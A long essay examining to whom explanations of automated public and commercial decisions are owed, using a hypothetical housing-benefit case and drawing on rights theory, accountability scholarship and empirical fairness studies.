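# To whom explanations of automated decisions are owed: affected people, their representatives or public overseers

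## What it means to owe someone an explanation

Public bodies and companies use computer systems to decide, or help decide, who gets a loan, who keeps a welfare payment and who loses a job. When such a decision goes against someone, many people think the organisation responsible owes them an explanation, and some laws require one. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) states that Article 86 of the European Union's AI Act entitles a person subject to certain high-risk automated decisions to "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role and the main elements of the decision.

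Article 86 gives the claim to the affected person, the individual the decision is about. The duty to explain falls on the decision-maker, the public body or company that uses the system and answers for its decisions. Writers disagree about whether the affected person should hold the claim. Some would let a lawyer or adviser receive the explanation instead. Others think decision-makers owe it mainly to the public, or that it should go to a court, regulator or auditor with the skill to check it.

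In a hypothetical case, a city council pays housing benefit to a tenant. A computer system gives every claim a risk score from 0 to 100, and the council stops payment on any claim above 80 until the claimant proves that she qualifies. The tenant's claim scores 86, mainly because the population register lists a second adult at her address whose income she never declared. The register is out of date, as the second adult was a lodger who moved out in March.

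The claimant needs to hear that the council thinks another adult lives with her, that it got this from the register, and that a letter from the lodger's new landlord would get her payment back. Her adviser at a law centre needs all of that, plus details that would mean little to the claimant, such as the regulation the council relied on and whether any official looked at the claim before payment stopped. If the council argues that revealing its fraud indicators would teach people to evade them, and a judge examines them in a closed hearing that neither the claimant nor her adviser may attend, the judge needs the indicators and the evidence behind them to decide whether the council acted lawfully. An auditor reviewing 10,000 stopped claims needs hardly any information about the lodger, but wants to know how many of the stops were mistakes, which groups they affected, how old the register data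 was and who approved the cut-off of 80.

If 9,400 of the 10,000 stops were correct, the auditor may reasonably report that the system works well, even though the claimant's stop was one of the 600 that were incorrect.

### Explaining to someone

The four accounts differ so much because explaining always has an audience. Seth Lazar (2022), in *Legitimacy, Authority, and the Political Value of Explanations*, defines explaining something as communicating information about it that lets a presumed audience reach a justified understanding of it. What counts as justified understanding depends on the audience's goals and abilities. If you ask how I built a Lego castle because you want to build one, I have to give you the steps. Merely feeling that you understand isn't enough for Lazar, so a soothing letter that leaves the claimant with a false picture of the decision doesn't explain it to her, and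 neither does a printout of the scoring code if she can't read code.

Lazar also separates causal explanations, which describe how a decision came about, from normative ones, which give the reasons meant to justify it. "Your score was 86" is a causal explanation, but it doesn't explain why someone with that score should lose their rent money.

A second distinction is between individual and system-level explanations. An individual explanation covers why the decision-maker made this decision about this person. A system-level explanation covers the rules, data, performance and authority behind a whole class of decisions. The claimant mostly needs the individual kind and the auditor the system-level kind, but the claimant might win her appeal faster if she also knew that the register runs months behind for everyone. *Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle* (2026) draws a similar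 contrast between affected people, who need the primary reasons for a decision, and supervisors, who need to understand the system's limitations, potential errors and fairness measures.

The recipient of an explanation is whoever actually gets it. A recipient other than the affected person is usually a proxy or an overseer. A proxy acts for a particular affected person, as a lawyer, benefits adviser, union representative or court-appointed advocate does. An overseer is a body that checks decisions for the public or the law, such as a court, regulator, ombudsman or auditor. In the example, the adviser works for the claimant, but the auditor does not and may never learn her name.

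A helper can support someone in understanding an explanation, or substitute for them by receiving it in their place. An adviser supports a claimant by going through the council's letter with her until she can follow it. The adviser substitutes for her if the council shows the adviser its indicators on condition that the adviser keeps them from her. The adviser may be equally loyal and able in both cases, but the claimant is informed only in the first.

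Support can also fail when the person giving it has no adequate explanation to pass on. *From Tool to Agent* (2026) describes workers who had to communicate an AI system's decisions to customers. They worked for the decision-maker and did not represent the customers. These workers wanted explanations they could use when talking to customers, and some had to explain decisions they could not fully understand or fix.

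### Debts and apologies

The claim that the council owes the claimant an explanation is stronger than the claim that it ought to give one. *Directed Duties* (May 2015) defines a directed duty as one that an agent owes to some party, who would be wronged if the agent violated it. Not every duty seems to be like this. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Rights* gives the example of a rich person who gives nothing to charity, which may be wrong, though no particular poor person can complain of being cheated. An employer who withholds wages, however, wrongs the employee, who can normally expect an apology and compensation as well as the money. Similarly, if the council fails in a merely general duty to be open, the claimant can object only as any resident can, but if it owes the explanation to her, she has a complaint that her neighbours lack.

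The person who is owed something can be different from the person who receives it, and both can be different from the person it is meant to help. Cruft (2026), in *What are Duties?*, borrows an example from the philosopher Joseph Raz. The British state owes child benefit to parents and wrongs them if it withholds the money, but the reason for the duty is the child's well-being.

Writing on AI often conflates being owed an explanation with receiving one. In *The Dual Nature of Explicability in AI Ethics*, Cheon (2025) moves between asking to whom an explanation is owed and asking to whom it should be intelligibly given, as though the two questions had the same answer. But Cheon also remarks that regulators might request explicable systems on behalf of the people whom decisions affect, in which case the regulator would receive an explanation that is owed to those people.

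Can the council meet its duty to the claimant by explaining itself to someone else? Some duties can be met this way. For example, a tenant can usually settle a rent debt by paying the landlord's letting agent. The French Civil Code, in the English translation published by the French Ministry of Justice, requires a debtor to pay the creditor or a person designated to receive payment. Payment to an unauthorised person is valid only if the creditor ratifies it or has benefited from it. Designating someone to receive payment doesn't replace the old obligation with a new one, so the landlord remains the creditor.

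Apologies seem to work differently. Suppose a council official wrongly accuses the claimant of fraud, regrets it, and apologises sincerely to a stranger on a train. The claimant still hasn't received an apology. Helmreich (2015), in *The Apologetic Stance*, describes an apology as something due to the victim and presented directly to her. On his account, even giving her the information isn't enough. He imagines Jack, who has betrayed Jill's secret, answering her questions one at a time, confirming that he told, that it was wrong, that he regrets it and that he won't do it again. Jill now knows everything she would learn from an apology, but Jack hasn't apologised.

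The Philosopher's *The Philosophy of Saying Sorry* (2010) notes that good practice in restorative justice, which brings offenders and victims into contact, allows apologies by letter, by video or through a third party. The essay is much more critical of Joeapology, a website where people post apologies that they don't intend the wronged person to see. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Apology*, representatives make public apologies on a group's behalf. Some theorists think these apologies address the general public as well as the victims, but nobody in that debate proposes leaving the victims out.

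An explanation is partly like a payment and partly like an apology, and the mixture depends on what the claimant needs it for. If she needs it to get her rent paid, her adviser can use it as well as she can, and probably better. *A Neuro-Symbolic Framework for Accountability in Public-Sector AI* (2025) treats explanations of benefit decisions in roughly this way, as legal instruments that support review and appeal. Telling the adviser then seems like paying a creditor's agent. But she may also want to know what the council believes about her, and whether taking another lodger next year will put her home at risk. An adviser sworn to secrecy can't tell her, and she won't learn it from having her payments restored. If the council ought to answer to her for cutting off her rent, answering to someone else seems rather like apologising to the wrong person.

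The debt comparison also gives less support than it first seems to for explaining a decision to someone other than the person affected. The letting agent can take the rent because the landlord appointed the agent. The claimant chose her adviser but not the auditor. Under the French rule, explaining the decision to the auditor would count as explaining it to her only if she approved afterwards or benefited from it. An audit that leads the council to restore her payment might meet that condition, but one that improves next year's system after she has lost the flat would not.

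The council can also give the same explanation to both the adviser and the claimant with little extra work, whereas it can't pay the same £600 to both. A decision-maker that tells only the adviser therefore needs a reason for leaving the claimant out, such as secrecy or her inability to follow the explanation.

### Who holds the claim

Two old theories of rights offer ways to identify the person to whom a duty is owed. Under the will theory, the duty is owed to whoever controls it, above all by being able to enforce or waive it. The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, described a rightholder as "a small scale sovereign" over someone else's duty. Under the interest theory, the duty is owed to whoever's interest grounds it. In Raz's version, a person has a right when some aspect of their well-being is, other things being equal, a sufficient reason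 to hold others under a duty.

The ordinary claimant holds the right to an explanation under both theories. She holds it on the will theory if the law lets her demand reasons from the council or drop the demand. She holds it on the interest theory because she has an interest in keeping her home and in correcting a false record about herself. The philosopher Kate Vredenburgh would add an interest in what she calls informed self-advocacy, which includes being able to represent one's own interests and contest mistakes.

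The will and interest theories lead to different conclusions if the claimant has advanced dementia and can neither demand an explanation nor decline one. The will theory implies that she has no right to an explanation, just as it implies that infants and comatose adults have no rights at all, and most people find this very hard to accept. Under the interest theory, she keeps her claim to the explanation, and a guardian receives it for her.

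Or suppose that only an ombudsman can compel the council to give reasons. On the will theory, the explanation would then seem to be owed to the ombudsman, though it would be strange to say that the ombudsman is the one wronged when the council refuses. One could reply that the law has given the power to the wrong party, but that reply needs some other way of identifying the right one. Nieswandt (2016) argues more generally, in *Authority and Interest in the Theory of Right*, that the test of who can enforce a duty is either false or empty outside its original legal setting.

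The interest theory's weakness is that too many people have an interest in the decision. The claimant's landlord badly wants the benefit restored, but that alone doesn't entitle the landlord to an explanation. Residents in general have an interest in the council spending money lawfully. Raz himself allows that the public's interest can support an individual's right. A journalist, for example, may protect sources because everyone gains from an independent press. The philosopher Frances Kamm objects that the journalist's own interest is then not enough to ground the duty, though Raz's definition requires it to be. Similarly, if the claimant's right to reasons rests partly on everyone's interest in honest administration, it is not obvious that the claim is hers alone. Lazar goes further and holds that decision-makers owe explanations primarily to the political community, whose members must be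 able to tell whether those with power over them use it legitimately and with authority.

May concludes that these theories, and a third based on who has standing to demand performance, all face serious difficulties, but that none can be rejected out of hand. They are still useful as tests. If the claimant is the holder under both the control and interest theories, there is good reason to think the council owes the explanation to her. When the two theories give different results, a writer who names a holder needs to argue for that choice.

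### Actors and forums

In the field of public administration, Mark Bovens's *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007) defines accountability as a relationship between an actor and a forum. The actor has an obligation to explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. All of these parts must be present. If the council publishes its scoring code on a website, this transparency may help a forum, but it doesn't amount to accountability because no particular body has to examine the code. If the council sends the claimant a letter she has no way to answer, it has only informed her. The consequences don't have to be formal penalties, and the forum doesn't have to impose them itself. Many ombudsmen, for example, can only expose a failure and leave parliament to press the minister.

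Bovens lists at least five kinds of forum:

- political: elected representatives, parties, voters and the media
- legal: courts
- administrative: auditors, inspectors and ombudsmen
- professional: peers who enforce a profession's standards
- social: interest groups, charities, clients and other stakeholders

The judge in the housing case is a legal forum and the auditor an administrative one. The claimant and her law centre are social forums, which Bovens doubts most because such groups often lack any power to judge or sanction. Different forums want different information and apply different standards, which Bovens calls the problem of many eyes. The council could satisfy the auditor on accuracy and still fail before the judge because it had no legal power to use the register this way.

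This account is useful for judging whether anyone can make the council answer, but it is a poor guide to whom the council wrongs by refusing. A court can question the council closely, but if the council misleads the court, it is the claimant who goes without money for rent. She may be owed an explanation that she has no power to get, while the auditor has that power but no personal stake. Much of the case for giving explanations to overseers, and much of the worry about doing so, starts from this mismatch.

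### Three questions

Any position on who should get explanations of automated decisions has to answer three questions, and the answers need not name the same person.

1. Who holds the claim, and so is wronged if no explanation comes?
2. Who must receive the explanation for the decision-maker to have done its duty?
3. Who may waive it?

On the will theory, the third is nearly the same as the first. But de Kenessey (2025), in *Two concepts of directed obligation*, argues that "owed to" covers two separable relations. In one, a person is typically the only one who can release another from a constraint by consenting. In the other, a person can demand that someone act, resent a failure and decide whether to forgive it. The claimant might have either without the other.

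Suppose the council offers to restore a resident's payments at once if she stops asking why it cut them off. She has rent due on Friday, so she agrees. If the claim to an explanation was hers alone and she was free to waive it, the council now owes no one an explanation. If the other residents had a claim as well, she could not waive it for them, and the auditor may still ask why the payments stopped.

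## The view that the affected person must be told

On the simplest view, the council in the housing case owes the explanation to the claimant herself. It hasn't done its duty until she has the explanation, and only she can release the council from giving it. The council may also explain the decision to her adviser, a judge or an auditor, but that doesn't count as telling her.

An explanation would be useful to the affected person, but that isn't enough to show that she must be told, because anything else that served the same purpose could replace it. If she wants an explanation only to get her rent paid, she would have no complaint against a council that paid her rent without giving one. Defenders of the view have to show that telling her matters for some further reason, and the best candidates come from moral philosophy and from legal writing on trials and due process.

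### Demanding an answer

In *Bipolar Obligation*, the philosopher Stephen Darwall starts from the observation that a demand is always addressed to someone. He ties moral obligation to accountability, so that anyone who has an obligation is open to legitimate demands from others. Often anyone may make the demand, as when you see a man kick a dog and tell him to stop. Directed duties, which Darwall calls bipolar obligations, are different. In *Why Obligations Can't Be Bipolar (Directed) All the Way Down*, he says that the person owed such a duty has an individual authority to hold the other accountable to her, which typically includes rights and privileges that not everyone has. If your neighbour breaks your window, the whole street may disapprove, but only you can demand the cost of the glass, let the matter drop or forgive him. *Civil Recourse as Mutual Accountability* (Darwall and Darwall,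 2011) connects this authority to private lawsuits, where the injured person decides whether to sue.

If the council replies only to the auditor, it has answered a question about its system from someone with a different kind of authority than the claimant has. It has not answered the claimant's own question about why it did this to her.

This supports her standing to demand an explanation better than it supports the claim that the explanation must reach her. A landlord has the same authority over a rent debt, but a tenant can still settle it by paying the letting agent. Darwall also leaves room for duties that we owe to no particular person. The review of his book *The Second-Person Standpoint* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews explains that we owe some obligations to the moral community. A duty to explain official decisions might be one of them.

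The legal philosopher Antony Duff understands responsibility as always being answerable to someone for something. A lecturer who turns up unprepared has to answer to the students and the department, but not to a curious stranger. In *Trials and Punishments* (1986), Duff argues that a criminal court should reach an accurate verdict and also try to show the defendant that it is justified, because the defendant is a rational agent who can understand and respond to reasons. This would explain why it seems wrong to try someone who can't follow the proceedings, even if the court would convict the right person.

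The claimant is in a similar position to Duff's defendant. A public body is using its power against her on the ground that she broke a rule, and she can understand why. If a court owes a burglar an attempt at justification, a council seems to owe a tenant no less when it stops her rent money, though the burglar may lose much more.

Duff's later book, *Answering for Crime* (2007), complicates the argument. In it, he argues that defendants answer to their fellow citizens, with the court acting for them, because crimes are wrongs that concern the whole political community. If the council must answer, it too might answer to citizens generally. Duff's account of the trial therefore helps the claimant much more if she is compared with the defendant than if the council is.

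### Persons and parcels

American lawyers make a related argument about due process, the constitutional guarantee of fair procedure when government takes away someone's life, liberty or property. Laurence Tribe, in *American Constitutional Law* (1978), distinguishes the rights to be heard and to be told why from any right to a different result. He bases both on the idea that being a person, rather than a thing, means at least having a say in what others do with you.

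Jerry Mashaw developed the idea in response to *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976), in which the US Supreme Court allowed the government to stop a man's disability payments without first holding a hearing. The court weighed his interest in the payments, the risk of a mistake and the likely value of extra safeguards, and the cost to the government. Mashaw objected that this calculation focuses on accuracy and leaves out the dignity of the people who go through the procedure. In *Due Process in the Administrative State* (1985), he explored a dignitary theory, on which being treated unfairly is distinct from losing, and a procedure can damage someone's self-respect whatever the result.

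Dignity, unlike usefulness, can explain why the claimant should get an explanation even if she can do nothing with it. But appeals to dignity can conflict. One person may find a form letter degrading, while another may find a long interview about her living arrangements much worse. Dignity also seems to require more than an explanation. The person Tribe describes has a say, but a claimant who receives a full explanation with no chance to reply does not. If dignity is the reason for telling her, the council should probably listen to her as well.

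### The flawless auditor

Suppose the city hires an auditor who never makes a mistake. Every night the auditor checks each payment stopped that day and corrects every error before anyone's rent is due. The rules are fair, and the council sends no letters.

Suppose an automated system stops a claimant's benefit payment at noon because it wrongly counts her lodger as an undeclared earner in her household. An auditor restores the payment by morning, so she never finds out. The system also stops the payment of a man who does live with an earner he hasn't declared. The auditor leaves his payment stopped, and he finds £600 missing from his account, but nobody will tell him why.

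Much of what the man lacks is practical information, such as whether to look for a cheaper flat or whether the money will come back if his household changes. The council could help him plan without explaining the decision, by sending him an accurate forecast of his payments for the next three years. But he still wouldn't know whether the council thinks he is a cheat or merely forgetful, so he couldn't own up, offer an excuse or argue that the rule is a bad one. The council would have handled his case correctly without treating him as someone who could understand the reasons.

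The claimant is a harder case for the view because she hasn't noticed anything. A defender might compare her to someone whose houseguest borrows the car without asking and returns it with a full tank. The owner has lost nothing, but many people would think the guest should mention it. Until he does, the owner can't object or forgive him, and on Darwall's account only the owner has the authority to do either. I suspect most people would feel this less strongly about a council's computer than about a guest.

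One reply is that people can demand only correct treatment. *Explanation and the Right to Explanation* makes a narrower case for looking at results. It argues that people's reasons for wanting explanations call for something difficult, perhaps impossible, to extract from automated systems, and it recommends evaluating automated decisions by their outcomes instead. Given the flawless auditor, a critic can go further and say that the man two streets away had no right to the £600, that he lost it under fair rules, and that a perfect check confirmed this. It isn't clear what else he has lost, other than the satisfaction of being told. Councils also renew parking permits every day without giving reasons, and nobody feels treated like an object.

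The permits show that the view needs a limit. It is plausible for decisions that impose a serious burden, but much less so for routine approvals. For burdensome decisions, though, the critic's reply seems too hasty. Suppose an employer dismisses a worker for a good reason and pays her everything due, but refuses to tell her the reason. She was going to retire that week, so she doesn't need to know it for her next job. She still seems to have a complaint, and she would still have one if a tribunal confirmed that the employer was right.

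Her complaint may be fairly minor. Someone who doesn't yet know whether they'll ever need housing benefit could sensibly prefer a council that explains nothing and wrongly stops no payments to one that explains every decision and wrongly stops 600 payments in 10,000, particularly if they have no savings. So the example of the flawless auditor gives us some reason to think that people have a claim to be told that is separate from their claim to correct treatment, but also that accuracy can outweigh it.

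### Consideration without a message

In *What we owe to decision-subjects*, Grant, Behrends and Basl (2023) argue that decision-makers owe affected people duties of consideration, and that automated decision-making sometimes violates them. So even when the result is right, something other than a message could be missing, contrary to what the critic and the defender both assume. The duties are partly epistemic, concerning what a decision-maker knows or has reason to believe, and partly practical, concerning how it acts. Opaque systems can lead to violations of these duties, which the three philosophers consider a weighty reason against using such systems for important decisions.

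In the housing case, the council would plausibly fail on the epistemic side if it relied on a score of 86 without knowing how old the register was, and on the practical side if it knew the claimant was about to lose her home but gave this no weight.

The council owes the claimant this consideration, but it could apparently give it without telling her anything. An official who reads the whole file, phones the lodger's new landlord, thinks about the rent and reaches a decision has considered her, even if the official writes to nobody. Another official could tell her a lot without considering her, by sending a warm, accurate letter assembled from the system's output and never opening the file.

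Many directed duties can be fulfilled without telling the person to whom they are owed. A doctor owes it to you to keep your medical history private, and can do so without ever contacting you about it. If the doctor gossips, that wrongs you even if you never find out. So showing that the council owes the claimant something doesn't show that it must tell her anything.

A defender could answer that proper consideration usually involves asking the person. Only the claimant may know that the lodger left in March, and she can't say so unless the council tells her what it suspects. That is a good argument for contacting her before the decision, but only as a way of collecting evidence, which the council wouldn't need if it already had the new landlord's letter. The defender could also say that she needs to know that someone has considered her case properly, but an inspector could assure her of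 that without giving her any of the reasons.

The flawless auditor may not satisfy Grant and colleagues either. If the council lets its system stop payments blindly and relies on the auditor to reverse the wrong decisions overnight, the claimant gets the right result from a decision-maker that never considered her. Whether the auditor's check counts as the council's consideration depends on how closely the two work together. In either case the failure is in how the council decides, and sending the claimant a letter wouldn't fix it.

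Duties of consideration are therefore owed to the affected person, but they don't require anyone to explain the decision to her. The case for telling her has to rest on the arguments from answerability and dignity. A council could owe her both consideration and an explanation.

### Experiments on voice and reasons

People seem to care about being heard even when it can't change the result. In *Voice, Control, and Procedural Justice* (1990), Lind, Kanfer and Earley had students work towards a target set by the experimenter. Some students could give their opinion before the target was settled, some only afterwards, when it was too late to change it, and others not at all. Those who spoke beforehand rated the procedure as fairest, but those who spoke too late still rated it as fairer than those who never spoke. A feeling of control explained some of the effect of having a voice, but not all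 of it. The experiment did not test whether being told the reasons for a decision has a similar effect, since people can be heard without learning the reasons.

Binns, Van Kleek and colleagues (2018), in *'It's Reducing a Human Being to a Percentage'*, studied explanations directly by interviewing 19 people in Britain about fictional computer decisions on loans, promotions, car insurance, overbooked flights and frozen bank accounts. Several interviewees objected on grounds close to Tribe's. One, reading about an employee whom a system had turned down for promotion, said sarcastically that it "really makes you feel like a valued employee!" Others complained that there was no room for negotiation or that the computer was judging someone by what other people had done. Interviewees were more accepting when an explanation named something the person could realistically change, such as asking for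 a smaller loan.

The researchers then ran two online experiments comparing four styles of explanation: how much each factor counted, what would have changed the result, a similar past case, and statistics for people of the same age, sex or income. In the first, 325 people each judged 12 cases, split into five groups of 65 that saw either a single style or no explanation. Style made no significant difference to how just the decisions seemed, except on a few ratings. Style did matter in the second experiment, where 65 people compared all four for the same refusal. Descriptions of a similar past case did worst, most consistently against statements of what would have changed the result. Most people who lose a benefit get one letter and have nothing to compare it with, so the first experiment is probably the better guide to how much style matters to them, although its participants were judging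 fictional strangers and had nothing at stake.

More recent evidence comes from people who imagined themselves subject to hiring decisions. Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt (2026), in *Do job seekers value procedure in AI hiring only for error correction?*, asked 1,919 American job seekers to choose one hypothetical hiring system from each of eight pairs. The systems varied independently in who made the decision, how many qualified applicants they wrongly rejected (10%, 20% or 30%), and whether they offered an explanation, a human alternative from the start, a human review after rejection and an independent bias audit.

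| Change to the hiring system | Increase in the chance that applicants chose it, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Wrongful rejections fall from 30% to 10% | 28.5 |
| A human makes the final decision | 27.2 |
| Human review after rejection | 15.6 |
| Human alternative from the start | 12.9 |
| Meaningful explanation | 12.8 |
| Independent bias audit | 6.8 |

Applicants do not seem to have wanted a human review only to correct mistakes, because they valued it about as much in systems that made many mistakes as in systems that made few. Across the whole range of error rates, the value of the review changed by less than five percentage points, a threshold below which the researchers had decided in advance to treat any change as negligible. The same was true of the explanation, the human alternative and the audit.

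This is evidence against the critic's view that people want procedure only for its results, but it doesn't refute that view. As Wang and colleagues point out, applicants may have doubted that a review would work in a system that often failed, which would hide any extra value a review had there. The test is also weaker for explanations than for reviews, because an explanation doesn't reverse a decision by itself. Even the best system rejected one qualified applicant in ten, so the experiment didn't test what people would choose under a flawless auditor. The audit in the experiment checked for bias across groups and couldn't correct an individual decision, which may be why applicants valued it about half as much as an explanation.

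Similarly, for public decisions, participants in *What Do People Want From Algorithms?* (2025) preferred government algorithms that came with explanations, notice, hearings and human involvement, though accuracy mattered most when they rated efficiency. These findings are good evidence that people other than philosophers care about being told. They don't establish that the council has a duty to tell anyone, because people can want things that nobody owes them.

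### Feeling respected

A person's sense that a decision was fair is also poor evidence that the decision-maker treated her with respect. Henning and Langenbach (2024), in *Bridging the Human-Automation Fairness Gap*, showed 4,250 people in Germany official letters rejecting a refugee's request for a transfer, a mother's application for a daycare place and a student's application to university. Some letters gave no reasons. Others said only that the authority had followed the applicable regulations, which is true of any lawful decision and so doesn't explain this one. The rest stated a general rule, and some also said why this applicant had failed or what would have changed the result.

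For automated decisions, the empty sentence about regulations raised the fairness rating by 0.30 points on a seven-point scale, compared with giving no reasons. Stating the rule raised it by 0.48, and explaining why this applicant had failed raised it by 1.22. People noticed the difference between real reasons and filler, but the filler still had some effect. In the university case, when a human had made the decision, letters with individual reasons did not score significantly higher than letters with the empty sentence.

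Human involvement can have the same effect. Chen, Hermstrüwer and colleagues (2026) ran two experiments in which 7,651 people judged sentencing, bail and arbitration decisions made by a human, by an algorithm, or by a human who had consulted an algorithm's recommendation. Participants saw purely human decisions as fairer than purely algorithmic ones, but no fairer than those made by a human who had consulted an algorithm, even when that human barely examined the recommendation. Among Black liberal participants, having a human in charge narrowed the gap but did not close it. The researchers warn of "human-washing", in which token oversight makes a flawed system look legitimate.

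Whether the council respects the claimant depends on what it does and why. She sees only a small part of that, so we can't judge from her feelings whether the council has done its duty. The careless official's warm letter could leave her feeling well treated, while the careful official could leave her furious. If the council chose its wording by testing which letters produced the fewest complaints, it might get very good fairness ratings while treating its claimants as a nuisance. Her feelings still matter, since humiliation is bad in itself and people who feel insulted may give up on claims they would win.

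### Appointing someone else to be told

If the claim is hers, then under both Darwall's account and the will theory of rights, she could release the council from it by saying she doesn't want to know. Some people would rather get their money back and never think about it again, and forcing an explanation on them would not seem respectful.

She must really have chosen to give up the explanation. A box she ticked on the application form, months before anything went wrong, is very little evidence of whether she wants an explanation for losing her rent money. It is worse if the council offers to restore her payments on condition that she stops asking, because it is using her need for the money to escape a duty. She can't know exactly what she is giving up until she has heard it, but patients face the same difficulty when they decline to hear test results. She only needs to know what the council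 decided, what kind of explanation is available and that she can change her mind. Even if she gives up the explanation, the council must still consider her case properly.

She can also appoint someone else to hear the explanation. Suppose she finds official letters upsetting and asks the council to explain everything to her brother, who will tell her what she needs to know. The council is then answering her through someone she chose, and she can question her brother, ask to see the letter or take over herself later. If she instead asks the council to tell her brother and asks him never to mention it, she has given up hearing the explanation and allowed him to have it. The council does not wrong her in either case, since she decided how it should deal with her.

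The case is different if a court or the council picks the person. Suppose the council explains its decision to an advocate whom she didn't choose and who may not tell her what the council said. On this view, the council still hasn't answered her, even if the advocate is cleverer than her brother and does far more to get her payments restored, because she neither received the explanation nor agreed to do without it. Secrecy might justify not telling her, as governments have argued in court cases on secret evidence, but telling the advocate would still not count as telling her. A court-appointed advocate who may tell her everything is much less of a problem, since the explanation can still reach her.

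The claimant with advanced dementia can't appoint a representative or waive her right to an explanation, so her guardian will have to receive most of it. A defender of the view can accept this without treating her as though she had agreed to it. The council should still tell her whatever she can follow, even if that is only that her home is safe and that the mistake wasn't hers.

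## The view that the person holds the right and an expert may help use it

A full and honest letter from the council may not help the claimant if she can't follow it or doesn't know what to do with it. Vredenburgh (2022), in *The Right to Explanation*, argues that people in her position have a right to an explanation and should also get free help in using it. The claimant still holds the right, as she does when the reason for telling her is dignity. But Vredenburgh bases the right on what an explanation enables the claimant to do, so it makes sense to ask whether someone else could do some of those things for her.

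### Why individuals hold the right

Vredenburgh takes from the philosopher T. M. Scanlon the idea that rights limit the discretion of decision-makers. Such limits are a burden, so a right exists only if it protects an important and widespread interest that is under threat, protects it better than the alternatives would, and imposes a tolerable burden. A burden is tolerable if nobody could reasonably reject the arrangement that imposes it.

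The interest in question is informed self-advocacy, which consists of three abilities:

- representation: putting your interests and values to the people who make the rules
- accountability: getting decision-makers to correct mistakes and unfairness
- agency: planning your own conduct around the rules to get what you want

The claimant exercises representation if she answers a council consultation about lodgers, holds the council accountable if she appeals, and exercises agency when she decides whether to take another lodger. Josef K., in Kafka's *The Trial*, has none of these abilities. The authorities arrest and execute him without telling him the charge, so he can't contest it and couldn't have avoided it.

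Vredenburgh argues that people need these abilities in hierarchies they can't avoid. Officials have power over claimants and know rules that claimants don't, but they know rather little about claimants' interests. Hierarchies also do a lot of good, and Vredenburgh doesn't think every difference in power justifies the burden of providing explanations. The burden is justified when people can't realistically opt out, which can be true of private institutions as well as public ones if they distribute something important enough, such as credit. A council that stops someone's rent money without giving reasons violates the right, while a golf club that doesn't explain why it rejected an applicant probably doesn't.

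The right is also a claim against the decision-maker, who must explain when asked. If the council explained its decisions only when it chose to, the claimant would still depend on its goodwill.

### Too simple, too complicated or too expensive

Different abilities call for different explanations. To comment on a rule, or to contest the way the council applied it, the claimant needs to know the rule and the main reasons for it. In 2017 the US Federal Communications Commission asked for public comments on repealing its net neutrality rules. Vredenburgh points out that if the commission had only asked whether internet providers should treat all data transmissions equally, many people wouldn't have known what the question meant. To plan, the claimant needs to know what people generally have to do to satisfy the rule.

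Explanations like these are hard to put in a form people can use. If the council tells the claimant that her "household circumstances" raised her score, she can understand this but can't do much with it. If it sends her every risk factor and how they combine, she needs an expert to read it, and she may not be able to afford one. The council could instead write an explanation just for her, but it would have to collect a lot of information about her and document its decisions in great detail. Vredenburgh thinks this would burden decision-makers too much.

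Tailored explanations can have a drawback for the affected person too. Barocas, Selbst and Raghavan (2019), in *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons*, note that to tailor an explanation, the decision-maker would have to know about other parts of the person's life, and that this knowledge may itself be harmful. They allow that someone who finds a complete model overwhelming might still prefer to disclose this information.

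Vredenburgh proposes giving people a less detailed explanation and more help with it. The decision-maker must describe its rules at a high level, and affected people must have access to free experts and advocates. The description covers how inputs relate to outputs, but leaves out the code and the details of how the program handled a particular case. The council might say that it adds points when the register lists an adult whose income the claimant hasn't declared and stops payment above 80, and explain why it thinks this is a sensible way to find overpayments. This is sometimes enough for people to correct mistakes. When campaigners in Australia publicised how the government estimated welfare debts, people could do so without knowing exactly how the system had handled their own case.

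Even clear rules take time to learn, and people have other things to do. Vredenburgh thinks it would be neither realistic nor desirable to expect everyone to master every institution that affects them. Without free help, a lawyer, who is paid to learn how to navigate legal rules, would have a better chance than a plumber of getting the same mistake corrected.

Experts who advise people for free can also notice things that no single claimant could. If forty people come to a law centre in one month about lodgers who moved out long ago, the adviser will suspect that the register is wrong. Vredenburgh calls such an expert a "collecting point" and argues that relying on one keeps costs down, because much of what the expert needs to know is how the institution works, not the details of one decision. *Enslaving the Algorithm* (2018) similarly suggests that people might get a better understanding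 of a model as a whole if many of them used their rights to an explanation at once.

### A lawyer in the family

Vredenburgh uses the case of Kyle Behm to argue that people need explanations as well as evidence. In 2012 and 2013 Behm applied for several low-skill service jobs in the United States. He was qualified for all of them, but every employer rejected him. All the applications involved personality tests. Behm had recently been diagnosed with bipolar disorder, and a friend told him that he had scored "red", the lowest result. Nobody explained the rejections to him. His father, a retired lawyer, complained to the federal Equal Employment Opportunity Commission that the companies were discriminating by using the tests.

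Vredenburgh doubts that Behm would have complained if his father hadn't been a lawyer. Most people can't easily tell when a decision-maker has relied on something it shouldn't. For example, an applicant who learns that she was rejected for a job because of her credit score probably doesn't know that the employer treats the score as a sign of trustworthiness, or that it may be a poor sign. Vredenburgh concludes that she needs the employer's reasons for thinking the score is relevant.

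Behm's case arguably supports free experts more than explanations. His father filed a complaint without the employers' reasons and without first teaching his son any discrimination law. A free lawyer could have done the same for other applicants. If contesting rejections were all that mattered, giving everyone a lawyer might be more useful than giving everyone an explanation.

Welfare claimants in Indiana lost the help they already had when a pilot programme automated decisions about eligibility, a case Vredenburgh draws from Virginia Eubanks's account. Claimants got notices refusing them benefits for "failure to cooperate" and didn't know what this meant. State Senator Vi Simpson said that they used to be able to call their caseworker and find out which paper was missing or which line they had forgotten to sign, but now had nobody to call.

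Indiana illustrates why people need experts, but it also suggests that high-level rules aren't enough. A claimant who forgot to sign page 7 needs to know that, and a general description of the rules won't include it. The caseworker could help because they could look up her case. Buijsman (2026), in *Accuracy is not all you need! The Reasons to Require AI Explainability*, makes a related point about publishing a system's goals, performance and biases. People can use this information to object to the system as a whole, but would still find it hard to challenge an individual decision without the reasoning behind it.

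Vredenburgh's experts would therefore often need the claimant's file as well as the rules. This makes the proposal more expensive. It would probably still be cheaper than writing a tailored explanation for everyone, because the council would have to open only the files of people who asked.

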